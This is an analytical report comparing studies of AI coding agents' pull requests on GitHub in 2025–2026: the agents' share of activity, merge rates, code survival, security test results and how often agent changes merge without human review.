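The November figures for Jules and Copilot are almost certainly wrong. Two products from different companies are very unlikely to lose 99% or more of their activity in the same four weeks while both remain on sale. It is more likely that Amplifying's method for detecting them broke, as its method for Codex did in November 2025, when Codex seemed to vanish for a time. The December edition nevertheless describes Copilot's decline as real. Part of it probably was, since Copilot had already fallen from 45,000 pull requests a week in December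 2025 to 14,000 in August. But NEWSru.co.il reports that use of GitHub's cloud agent rose by 230% in a year, over roughly the same period. Both could be true if the growth was in private repositories, or if Copilot was adding commits to existing pull requests instead of opening new ones, as it has done by default since March.

The December edition also repeats August's all-time totals instead of updating them. These include 4.2 million pull requests for Claude Code, which now opens more than that in less than three weeks. The weekly series is safer to use.

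### Agents' share of public pull requests

Amplifying also estimates the share of all public pull requests that carry an agent's mark, and its results vary a good deal. One version of its *Agent Trends* page (2026) gave 32.5% for samples through September 27. A version three days newer gave 21% for samples through October 31, and the December report gives 17.8% for samples through November 29.

The fall from a third to less than a fifth in two months may have more to do with the sampling than with a real change. Each sample takes the 1,000 most recent public pull requests. At 11 million a week, GitHub's users and their software create that many in about a minute, so a single company's scheduled job or the time of day in California can shift the result.

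Amplifying used a steadier method, counting every pull request in a month for repositories in 32 programming languages. It found an agent's mark on 22% of pull requests in July and 30.1% in October. The October share was 42.6% for Swift, the language of most iPhone apps, and 16.3% for Vue, which developers use for websites. The daily counts imply a similar overall share of about 26%, since Claude Code marked 19.8% of public pull requests on October 31 and accounted for about three-quarters of the six agents' total that month.

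Between a fifth and a third of public pull requests in the autumn of 2026 showed visible signs of agent involvement. GitHub's figure for the whole platform is higher. Teams working in private repositories may use agents more, or GitHub may detect agents that leave no public trace. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the published figures.

### Older bots

Bots were opening pull requests on GitHub long before coding agents existed. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, and Renovate propose updates when there are new versions of the packages a program relies on, which other people usually maintain. A bot called Pull keeps copies of a project up to date with the original.

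In early 2026, these bots still opened far more pull requests than the agents with their own accounts. Over the 30 days Tianzhou covered, Dependabot opened 403,000, Pull 272,000 and Renovate 120,000, while Copilot opened 88,943. Coding agents and similar AI tools opened 9% to 10% of all pull requests from bot accounts, up from almost none a year earlier.

A dependency bot applies a fixed rule, typically to change a version number, so a reviewer knows what kind of change to expect before opening the pull request. An agent that fixes the postcode bug writes new logic, and another agent given the same task might write something different. A large number of Dependabot pull requests is therefore weak evidence that people have handed over much of a program's design.

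Robbes and colleagues remove dependency bots before calculating anything. Amplifying keeps them in the total but counts them separately. The bots made up 19% of its June sample, compared with 21% for agents, and 7.4% of its November sample, compared with 17.8% for agents. Without the bots, the agents' share would have been 26% in June and 19% in November, a fall of about seven percentage points instead of three.

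### AIDev and *Agentic Much?*

Two research projects examined public repositories more closely. The first is AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built in 2025 to help researchers study agents' pull requests. It contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A subset covers the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with 100 or more stars. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, and researchers use the number of stars as a rough measure of popularity.

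The smaller set is only 3.6% of the whole, so more than 96% of the agents' pull requests were in projects that few people had bookmarked. Many such repositories are personal experiments or coursework, so studies of professional practice tend to use the smaller set. AIDev alone can't show what share of all pull requests come from agents, because that would require a matching count of everyone else's. Codex also led by so much in 2025 that a collection from that year consists mostly of its work. Findings from AIDev may not hold for a year in which most of the detectable agent activity comes from Claude Code.

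Robbes and colleagues instead asked how many projects use coding agents at all. They began with public repositories that had at least ten stars and kept those with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. They excluded forks, which are copies of other projects. This left 128,018 projects they could analyze.

On February 21, 2026, 12.08% of these projects had agent files or named such files in a list of files to exclude from the repository. Among the remaining projects, 11.51% had commits or pull requests with an agent's mark. The conservative estimate combines both groups, which make up 22.20% of all the projects.

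The higher estimate tries to account for projects that used agents but had neither instruction files nor marked commits. Only 61% of the projects identified from files also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same share of agent users among projects without files, the 12,951 found there represent about 21,220. That raises overall adoption to 28.66%. The researchers call this a very rough approximation because nobody can observe these additional projects. The assumption of an equal share is also debatable, because projects that set up instruction files may be more open about using agents than projects that don't. In that case, the true figure would be higher still.

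By the end of May 2026, the estimate had risen to between 31.63% and 38.23%. This may be too low, because the researchers chose their sample in August 2025, which excludes projects started since then, and newer projects use agents much more. In February, 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. Agent files were also common in the projects with the most pull requests, at 25%, although agents' own pull requests may have helped put some projects in that group.

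### Why the shares differ

Agents drafted 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and over 40% by September. Roughly a quarter of established public projects used agents in February 2026, but that figure is not part of the same trend, because a project counts as an adopter whether an agent made one commit or thousands.

An invented example of ten projects shows how much adoption, the share of projects that use agents, can differ from the share of pull requests that agents draft. Seven projects never use agents and open ten pull requests each. Two others also open ten each, and an agent drafts one of each project's ten. The last project opens 60, all drafted by agents. Adoption is therefore 30%, while agents draft 62 of the 150 pull requests, or 41%, even though the typical project has none drafted by agents.

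Agent use is similarly uneven across real projects. Of the projects where Robbes and colleagues found agent files, 35% had no commits marked as agent-assisted, while in 19% agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits since adoption. A platform-wide share gives most weight to whoever opens the most pull requests, and agents can open them around the clock, so heavy users raise the total.

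The choice of projects affects the estimate at least as much as the detection method does. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found an agent's mark on 0.54% of commits to 15 large open-source projects in the first half of 2026. Searching for two more kinds of mark raised that to 1.05%. The original, narrower search found marks on 3.57% of commits when applied to several thousand repositories behind widely used packages.

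| Source | What it counts | Where | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Pull requests with an agent's first draft | All of GitHub, almost certainly including private repositories | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Public repositories in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests | November 2026 | 17.8% |
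| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | 128,018 established public projects | February 2026 | 22% to 29% |

The highest and lowest shares come from narrower groups. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, reports that autonomous agents account for 48% of pull requests at the companies that have gone furthest in adopting AI. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in a million repositories of critical open-source software in May 2026. Part of the gap comes from different dates and definitions, but the groups are also very different. A company can tell its engineers to use agents and pays for the tools, while the volunteers who maintain an open-source library decide for themselves whether to use them.

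## What fraction of agent pull requests is merged, and how does the merged code hold up?

In popular open-source projects, most agent pull requests are merged. Researchers using data from 2025 put the rate between 61% and 77%, depending on which pull requests they counted. But in a large dataset of development teams, only a third of agent pull requests were merged within 30 days. Developers rewrite merged agent code somewhat sooner than merged human code, though one comparison found about the same number of bugs in each.

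### Merge rates and what they count

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset in repositories with at least 500 stars. Of 11,048 agent pull requests, 6,774 (61%) were merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers AIDev's larger set of repositories with at least 100 stars and includes pull requests that were still open. Of 33,596 pull requests, 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without merging and 6.9% were open. Excluding the open ones raises the merge rate to 77%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also reports a 77% merge rate, for 9,428 closed agent pull requests in 489 popular Python repositories.

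The much lower figure comes from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Its *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ’26* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Within 30 days, 32.7% of agent pull requests had merged, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. The 30-day limit doesn't seem to cause the gap, since LinearB says its findings also hold with a limit of 7 or 14 days, or with no limit.

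The 32.7% merge rate is probably lower than a typical organization's. When LinearB ranked organizations by their merge rate for agent pull requests, the top 60% all had rates of about 42% or more. The overall rate can be lower than that if the organizations with the worst rates also opened the most agent pull requests. The mix of agents may also have lowered the overall rate, since LinearB's chart of merge rates by tool shows only Copilot and Devin, which also had low rates in AIDev.

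LinearB suggests that many agent pull requests fail because nobody is responsible for them. Teams often give agents minor tasks that have been waiting for months, and no developer then pushes to get the result merged. The waiting times fit this explanation. A quarter of agent pull requests waited more than 17.6 hours for a review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for pull requests written without AI.

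These rates describe agents from 2025, and the models behind them have improved a great deal since. A newer dataset is more informative about merge speed than about acceptance. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) examined 18,375 agent-supported pull requests from 391 Java repositories and found a median time to merge of 0.6 hours, against 9.7 hours for human pull requests. The difference may reflect small projects as well as greater trust in agents, because half of these repositories had three stars or fewer, and in a small project the developer who asks for a change can often merge it at once.

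### No agent has a single merge rate

The three studies of popular repositories also give figures for individual agents. The percentages in the last two columns follow from the researchers' counts.

| Agent | 100+ stars, open ones included (Nachuma and Zibran) | 500+ stars, closed, with human comments (Peralta and colleagues) | Python, 100+ stars, closed (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
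| Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | – | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | – | 61.0% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| All five | 71.5% | 63.1% | 77.4% |

Copilot's merge rate is 43% in one column and 69% in another, partly because an unusually large share of its pull requests were still open, which lowers the rate only when the total includes open pull requests. The rates also depend on which projects are included. Cursor is level with Codex in the middle column but 36 percentage points behind it in Python projects. The Claude Code figures are the least certain, because each comes from only about 200 pull requests.

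The bottom row depends heavily on Codex. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's set of popular repositories. Without Codex's pull requests, the overall merge rate would fall from 71.5% to about 51%.

### Code that a person has already seen

Codex's high merge rate may depend more on when people first see its code than on the code's quality. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 Copilot could open a draft pull request on its own, while Codex opened one only after a person approved.

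Suppose two agents each write 100 changes, of which 60 are good enough to merge. One agent opens a pull request for every change, so its merge rate is 60%. The other shows each change to a developer, who throws away 30 of the bad ones before they become pull requests. 60 of the remaining 70 are merged, so its merge rate is 86%. The agents are equally good, but their merge rates differ because GitHub has no record of the 30 discarded changes.

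Merge times suggest something like this happened. Popescu and colleagues sampled 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, in repositories of any popularity. The median Codex pull request merged half a minute after it opened, too soon for anyone to have read much code, compared with 24 minutes for the median human one. The researchers suggest that developers had either already reviewed the code in Codex's own interface or given Codex very simple work.

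In the same sample, Codex and Claude Code pull requests were merged more often than human ones, while those from Copilot and Devin were merged less often. Repository popularity doesn't fully explain this pattern. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of human ones, but Codex's merge rate was about the same in more popular projects. The gap between Copilot and humans was widest in the most popular repositories, where Copilot's merge rate was about 27 percentage points lower.

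### Who submits the pull request

An agent's merge rate may also depend on whether it opens pull requests from a bot account, as Copilot and Devin do, or from the developer's own account, as Codex and Claude Code do. Developers can often merge their own pull requests in projects they help run, whereas a bot's pull request has to wait for someone to take responsibility for it.

Yoshioka and colleagues tested 64 features of pull requests to see which best predicted a merge. Features of the submitter, such as their number of followers and past reviews, accounted for 76% of the statistical model's explanatory power for agent pull requests and 69% for human ones. The most important feature was whether the same account submitted the pull request and handled the merge. When it did, the odds of merging were 5,419 times as high for agent pull requests and 219 times as high for human ones.

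Ratios that large probably reflect the measure more than any advantage for the submitter, since developers who handle the merge of their own pull request have nearly always decided to accept it. The raw shares are easier to interpret, with the submitter's account merging 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. A high merge rate for agents may therefore mainly show that developers accept work they asked for themselves.

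A fairer comparison is between the same developers' pull requests in the same projects, with and without an agent. Watanabe and colleagues did this with 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 open-source projects. Farrag (2026) reports in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Claude Code's pull requests merged less often than human ones from the same authors and projects. Popescu and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Code in their broader sample, but both results can be correct. If developers who use Claude Code tend to work in projects where nearly everything merges, its pull requests can merge more often than the human average, even though those developers' handwritten ones merge more often still.

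The matched comparison is better evidence about the agent, but it can't control for differences between tasks. Developers might give an agent the speculative tasks and do the important ones themselves. The agent's pull requests would then be merged less often even if its code were just as good.

### The task and the size of the change

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted agent pull requests by type of task. Pull requests for narrow, well-defined tasks were generally merged more often than those that required a broad understanding of the project. They also divided the time between an agent's first and latest pull request in each repository into four equal periods. The gap in merge rates between types of task had narrowed by the last period, but the overall merge rate had stayed fairly stable. So there is little sign that projects became more willing to merge agents' work as they gained experience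 with it.

Nachuma and Zibran found that larger changes merge less often, even after accounting for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone reviewed it. In LinearB's data, the median agent pull request was 89 lines, compared with 26 for those written without AI, which may explain some of the difference in merge rates. But size can't explain why some agents do better than others. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median Claude Code pull request changed 376 lines and the median human one about 60, yet Claude Code's pull requests merged more often.

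Getting any review was the strongest predictor of a merge in Nachuma and Zibran's analysis, while adding tests made no clear difference. But Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging for agent pull requests and 2.7% higher odds for human ones. Perhaps reviewers look at an agent's change when it seems promising, then write many comments only if it needs a lot of correction. Neither analysis can show whether the reviews themselves changed the outcome.

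### Why projects turn agents' work down

Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests to check whether every rejection was a failure by the agent. Two people independently sorted each one, using comments, test results and how it was closed, and they agreed in nearly all cases.

| Reason | Typical evidence | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's change failed | Failing tests, or a reviewer saying the change didn't work | 126 | 35.7% |
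| Something in the workflow | A duplicate, a replacement by other work, inactivity, or a pull request opened as a trial | 110 | 31.2% |
| Unknown | Often closed without a comment | 117 | 33.1% |

Peralta and colleagues conclude that agents' failures were not the main reason for rejection, but this depends on the 117 pull requests with no visible reason for rejection. The agent had failed in 53% of the 236 pull requests with a visible reason. If it had also failed in all 117 unknown cases, the share among all 353 would be 69%.

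The boundary between the agent's failures and workflow problems is debatable too. Inactivity counts as a workflow problem, but a reviewer may have stopped responding because the code looked too poor to be worth fixing. A duplicate may contain good code, since a developer who asks two agents for the same postcode fix and keeps the better one will reject the other even if both work. Most of Devin's rejections were workflow problems or unexplained, and only 24% showed a clear agent failure, compared with 48% of Codex's. The difference could be another effect of filtering, if developers discarded Codex's duplicates and false starts before they became pull requests.

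Farrag summarizes two other studies that sorted rejections differently. Ehsani and colleagues also labeled rejected pull requests by hand and found that most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. Hindi and colleagues used a language model to classify rejected pull requests that had review comments, and found that most were rejected because the code didn't work properly. But most rejected pull requests had no comments on individual lines of code, so this method leaves out the ones that people ignored.

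The reasons a study finds for unmerged pull requests also depend on its list of categories. Nachuma and Zibran assigned a single main reason to each of 30 unmerged pull requests. Ten involved a disagreement about design, seven were incomplete, and only two had failing or incorrect tests. They chose the sample partly by hand, so these proportions may not apply more widely. But design disagreements are worth separating from faulty code, because a change can work exactly as requested and still be one the project's maintainers don't want.

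Merged pull requests aren't always the agent's work alone. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 of these and found that reviewers had helped improve 56 (15%). In half of those, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. Reviewers helped improve 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and one of Codex's 167.

### How long the code lasts

Popescu and colleagues also took 1,560 commits from each of five agents and 1,560 from people, all from pull requests that were eventually merged. They normally used the first commit in each pull request, to capture the agent's own work before anyone reviewed it. They then checked the code three days, one week and three weeks later.

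Their survival rate is the fraction of added lines that remain unchanged:

survival rate = added lines still unchanged ÷ lines added

If the postcode fix added 20 lines and 15 are unchanged after three weeks, its survival rate is 75%. The churn rate measures rewriting more broadly. It is the number of lines added or modified since the commit in the files it touched, divided by all the lines changed.

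Human code lasted longer than agent code at every check. Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days, a larger share than for any agent. Agents' commits also had higher churn. Most human commits had churn rates below 0.4, while many of Claude Code's were between 0.8 and 1. The agents' median churn rose only slightly after the third day, so most of the rewriting happened within the first three days.

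The differences in survival were statistically significant but small. Popescu and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups are alike and −1 or 1 when they don't overlap. The values for survival were between −0.05 and −0.14. Ignoring ties, −0.14 means that a randomly chosen agent commit would have a lower survival rate than a randomly chosen human one 57% of the time. Some of the differences in churn and deletions were larger, with values for the two measures ranging from about 0.04 to 0.29.

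Some of this rewriting may have happened before the merge. The measurement begins with the first commit in the pull request, so if a reviewer asked for corrections and the agent made them the next day, the lines it replaced count as lost. Developers also rewrite code that isn't bad. Someone building a new app with an agent may change the same page five times in a week because they keep having better ideas. Code in an abandoned project all survives, whatever its quality, because nobody changes it.

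### Bugs and reverts

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for bugs more directly, comparing how often 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones contained commits that introduced bugs. The agents' rate was similar or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. So agents' code can change more often after it is written without being noticeably buggier. But the study covered only merged changes in popular Python projects, whose maintainers had already rejected the agents' weaker work, and it couldn't count bugs that nobody has found.

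Reverts are easier to count than bugs but harder to interpret. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use them as a main measure because a team may undo a change during a redesign even if nothing was wrong with it. A low number of reverts can also be misleading, because developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they can't revert a fault they haven't noticed.

Suppose the agent's postcode fix shows customers their postcode on the checkout page. It works for every real postcode, so the tests pass and a developer merges it. But the page also accepts computer code typed into the postcode box, and an attacker can use this to run a program in another customer's browser. Nobody complains or reverts the change, and its lines survive, even though it is unsafe. Finding this kind of flaw requires a security test.

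### Veracode's security tests

Veracode, which sells software security tools, has run such tests on AI models since 2025. It asks models to write code in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#, without mentioning security, then checks the result for one of four kinds of flaw. One is cross-site scripting, the flaw in the postcode example. The others are SQL injection, which lets an attacker run commands on a database; weak cryptography; and log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records.

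Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (July 2026) reports that code from more than 100 models passed security tests 56% of the time on average, almost the same as a year earlier. Nearly all the code compiled into a working program, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*. Models sold for coding did no better than general ones. Pass rates varied much more by programming language, at 63% for Python and 30% for Java, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

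The 56% is now out of date. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%. It gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The highest score has risen by only one point since then, while the average has risen more.

In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) compares the July and October results and shows that the improvement is also uneven. The pass rate stayed at about 87% for weak cryptography and about 83% for SQL injection, and rose from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. Most of the gain therefore came from log injection. Vonk adds that Veracode's announcement doesn't include the number of tasks of each kind, which makes it hard to judge what a change of a few points means.

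Veracode's 62% pass rate comes from tasks in which a security flaw could arise, so the 38% failure rate can't be applied to merged agent pull requests. Many real pull requests just correct documentation or change a button's color. A coding agent may also run tests and revise its work, and a reviewer may catch what it misses. However, code passes if it avoids the flaw Veracode was looking for, even if it has others. A checkout page could pass and still let customers see each other's orders. The results also don't show whether a developer given the same request would do better.

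## How many agent changes are merged without a human review?

Estimates of how many merged agent pull requests on public GitHub had no human review in 2026 range from about 12% to 54%. The 12% estimate is for February and counts review by the developer who prompted the agent. The 54% estimate is for July and August and excludes review by that developer. In data from 2025, 84% of agent pull requests had no visible human reviewer. Developers' habits changed over this period, but much of the spread comes from how researchers measured review and which projects they chose.

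### From over half to about an eighth

The 12% comes from Agarwal and colleagues, whose sample is the largest. They identified 16,317 public repositories that had at least ten stars, weren't copies of other projects, and had received pull requests from both agents and people between mid-May and mid-November 2025. They grouped these by level of activity and agent use, then drew 3,000 at random, taking from each group in proportion to its size. They could still retrieve 2,860 of the 3,000, and collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from them, dating from January 2020 to February 2026.

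In mid-2025, over 50% of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%. The share for human-written pull requests stayed near 14% throughout. These figures measure only whether someone left a review, so reviewers could have become quicker to approve over the same period.

These rates pool every pull request in a month, so projects that merge more count for more. When each project counts equally, an average of 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones merged with no human review. These averages cover the whole period, including the early months when most agent work had no human review. In the median project, the rate was near zero every month for both agent and human pull requests.

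An invented example shows how all of these can be true. Suppose six of ten projects each merge 50 agent pull requests and review them all. Three one-person projects merge ten each and review none. The last project merges 20 and reviews half. Of the 350 pull requests, 40 (11%) had no review. The average of the ten projects' rates is 35%, and the median is zero. The pooled rate is the best guide to how much unreviewed agent work enters public code, while the average is a better guide to how many projects merge such work.

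Agarwal and colleagues also report that 34% of repositories with agent pull requests merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and 13% did in February 2026. Part of that drop could have occurred because projects merged more agent pull requests per month, which makes it less likely that all of them go unreviewed. A project that reviews half of its agent pull requests has a 50% chance of leaving them all unreviewed in a month when it merges one, but a 3% chance when it merges five. The pooled rate doesn't have this problem, so the improvement in these projects was probably real.

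Some kinds of agent changes go unreviewed much more often than others. Among projects that merge anything unreviewed, the no-review rate for agents was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rate ranged only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to continuous integration. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects are deciding which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. This is plausible because a bad test can't break the product by itself, although it can let a later faulty change through.

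The choice of agent may also explain some of the pattern. Codex's pull requests are especially likely to merge unreviewed, and research that Amplifying cites found that Codex's work leans toward features and tests. The high rate of unreviewed merges for tests could therefore be partly due to Codex.

### When the only reviewer is the person who prompted the agent

Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed if any person, including its author, took part in the discussion. When an agent wrote the code, they treat the developer who prompted it as the author. Their averages across projects show how much the review rate depends on whether the author's participation counts.

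| People in the discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or prompting developer | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who instructed the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. The agent share falls to 25.4% if the agent is treated as a tool and the developer as checking their own work. The lower figure is the better measure of independent review, because a developer who misunderstood something when writing the instructions may still misunderstand it when reviewing the code.

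Agarwal and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests within each of 1,553 projects and still found more author-only review for agents, so the difference isn't just due to agents being more common in one-person projects. They also calculated, for each project in each month, the share of human-reviewed pull requests that only the author reviewed. That share was zero in roughly half of these project-months, which suggests that many projects that review agents' work routinely involve a second person.

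Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) used two datasets in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. One was MOSAIC-3M, which appears to be the same 111,969 pull requests that Popescu and colleagues used to study merge times. In projects with more than 100 stars, 49% of the merged agent pull requests from June and July 2025 had no comment or review from a person other than the author, compared with about 20% in a sample of 158 human ones from the same dataset.

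The two studies disagree about how often a pull request's author is its only reviewer. Soualhi and Suleiman found that ignoring authors' own comments changed the review status of only about 3% of pull requests in MOSAIC-3M, agent and human combined. Agarwal and colleagues put author-only review at 40.1% for agent pull requests and 21.5% for human ones. Soualhi and Suleiman studied more popular projects and used older data, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially for human pull requests. The researchers may have counted different kinds of author activity as review. If some of the activity behind the 40.1% figure is weak evidence that the author read the code, such as a request to rerun the tests, then the true no-review rate is higher than Agarwal and colleagues report.

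### Reviews by AI alone

AI review tools now comment on many pull requests automatically. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) separates AI review comments from human ones in the AIDev dataset. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, 61% had no review of any kind. AI alone reviewed 59% of the remaining 12,975.

Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests in the repositories where they had data on both. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

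| | Agent, all repositories | Agent, matched repositories | Human, matched repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI alone | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Some human review | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Across all the repositories, only 16% of agent pull requests had any human review. In the matched repositories, people took part in agent pull requests about as often as in human ones (30% and 31%). The overall figure is lower because the remaining repositories contributed 23,980 agent pull requests, and only about 10% of those had a human review. Duma and colleagues have no human pull requests from these repositories, so they can't tell whether the developers there also left each other's work unreviewed.

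These rates are far from Agarwal and colleagues' results partly because Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had approved it. If a colleague read the postcode fix, found nothing wrong and clicked "approve" without commenting, the fix would still count as unreviewed. The human column shows a large gap too. Duma and colleagues found that 69% of human pull requests had no human review, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found 14% when they pooled pull requests and 30.5% in the average project. Because Duma and colleagues' method overstates the no-review rate for both agents and people, the comparison between the two is more informative than either rate by itself.

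Duma and colleagues' method may overstate human review because it counts comments that don't show whether the commenter read the code. In the matched repositories, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Someone who writes such an instruction may have read the code closely or may have seen only that a test failed. Even the comments they class as direct human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

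Duma and colleagues' sample also includes pull requests that never merged. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests and found that 45% of those with only AI review merged, compared with 68% of those with only human review. AI-only review is therefore probably less common among merged agent pull requests than in Duma and colleagues' sample as a whole.

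This difference in merge rates doesn't show that AI review causes changes to fail. A review tool may comment on every pull request, including ones that people ignore because they don't expect to merge them. But when Chowdhury and colleagues read 98 pull requests that had closed after AI-only review, they found that in 60% of them, no more than 30% of the feedback was useful in their judgment.

### Codex's effect on the totals

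The measured share of agent changes merged without human review can depend as much on the dataset as on the definition of review. Soualhi and Suleiman found that 79% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev had no comment or review from a second person, compared with 49% in MOSAIC-3M, even though they used the same months, popularity threshold and definition for both datasets.

Most of the gap seems to come from Codex. It wrote 16,935 of the 21,855 agent pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman analyzed from AIDev, or 77%, but only 11% of those from MOSAIC-3M. Codex also accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges in AIDev. These figures imply that no second person reviewed about 92% of Codex's merged pull requests in AIDev, compared with about 35% for the other agents combined. Few of the other agents' pull requests came from Claude Code, because most of its AIDev records lacked the file lists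 needed for the analysis.

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the history of 29,585 merged or closed AIDev pull requests. They found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were merged or closed without a review or a request for one, compared with 37.6% of Claude Code's and 34.6% of Cursor's. Some developers had probably already read the code in Codex's own interface.

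This dominance of one agent explains much of Duma and colleagues' 61%. Including unmerged pull requests seems to matter less. Duma and colleagues found no human review on 84% of AIDev's agent pull requests, merged or not. That is close to Soualhi and Suleiman's 79% for merged ones, though the two studies defined review differently.

A change in the mix of agents may also have contributed to the fall that Agarwal and colleagues found. If Claude Code overtook Codex in their sample, as it did on public GitHub, the no-review rate would have fallen even if no project had changed its habits. That change alone probably wouldn't have lowered the rate to 12%, since the rate for agents other than Codex was about 35% in AIDev in mid-2025.

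### Amplifying's samples from 2026

The most recent figures come from Amplifying's tracker. *Autonomy* (2026) reported that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged from May 7 to June 5 had no human reviewer. A later edition put the rate at 54.5% of 268 for July 16 to August 14. The tracker counts a pull request as human-reviewed only if someone other than the author reviewed it, excluding bots. Its headline rate covers repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars.

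The samples can't establish that oversight weakened over the summer. They include so few pull requests that chance can move each rate by about six percentage points in either direction. Amplifying also samples up to 120 pull requests per agent, regardless of how many each agent produces, so the combined rate depends on which agents it includes. The later edition added an agent called ZCode, and humans reviewed only 13% of its pull requests.

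| Agent | No human reviewer, May–June | No human reviewer, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| Copilot | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Devin | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| Codex | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 55.6% |

These five agents have recent rates in both editions. Their simple average rose from 44% to 48%, less than half the increase in the headline rate. If each agent is weighted by the number of pull requests it opened in mid-August, the average falls from 59% to 55%, because Claude Code opened the most and its rate fell. This weighting is rough, since the August counts cover all public repositories, and each agent's rate is based on only a few dozen pull requests. But it shows that even the direction of the trend is uncertain.

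The account that opens the pull request also affects these rates. Suppose the developer who assigned the postcode fix also reviews it. Amplifying counts a human reviewer if Copilot's bot account opened the pull request, but not if Claude Code opened it from the developer's own account. This may partly explain why Copilot's no-review rate is so low, but it can't be the only reason, because Devin also has a bot account and its no-review rate is about as high as Codex's.

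Human review is even less common when smaller personal projects are included. In July and August, 68% of Claude Code's merged pull requests across all public repositories had no human reviewer. The share was 80% for Codex and 87% for Devin. Many of these projects may have no one else to review the changes.

### How the estimates fit together

The estimates become easier to compare once the table separates studies that accept any person as a reviewer from those that exclude the author.

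| Source | Pull requests | Period | No human review: agent | No human review: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any person counts** | | | | |
| Agarwal and colleagues, pooled | Merged | February 2026 | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average project | Merged | May 2025 to February 2026 | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Duma and colleagues, matched repositories | Merged and unmerged | AIDev, mostly 2025 | 70% | 69% |
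| **Author excluded** | | | | |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average project | Merged | May 2025 to February 2026 | 75% | 52% |
| Soualhi and Suleiman, MOSAIC-3M | Merged | June and July 2025 | 49% | About 20% |
| Amplifying | Merged | May and June 2026 | 44% | – |
| Amplifying | Merged | July and August 2026 | 54% | – |

When anyone, including the author, counts as a reviewer, agents' and people's changes go unreviewed at rates within a few points of each other in every row, though those rates range from 12% to 70%. When the author doesn't count as a reviewer, agents' changes go unreviewed more often, by 23 points in one study and about 29 in the other. So developers who use agents seem about as likely as other developers to leave some trace of review, but it is less likely to come from a second person.

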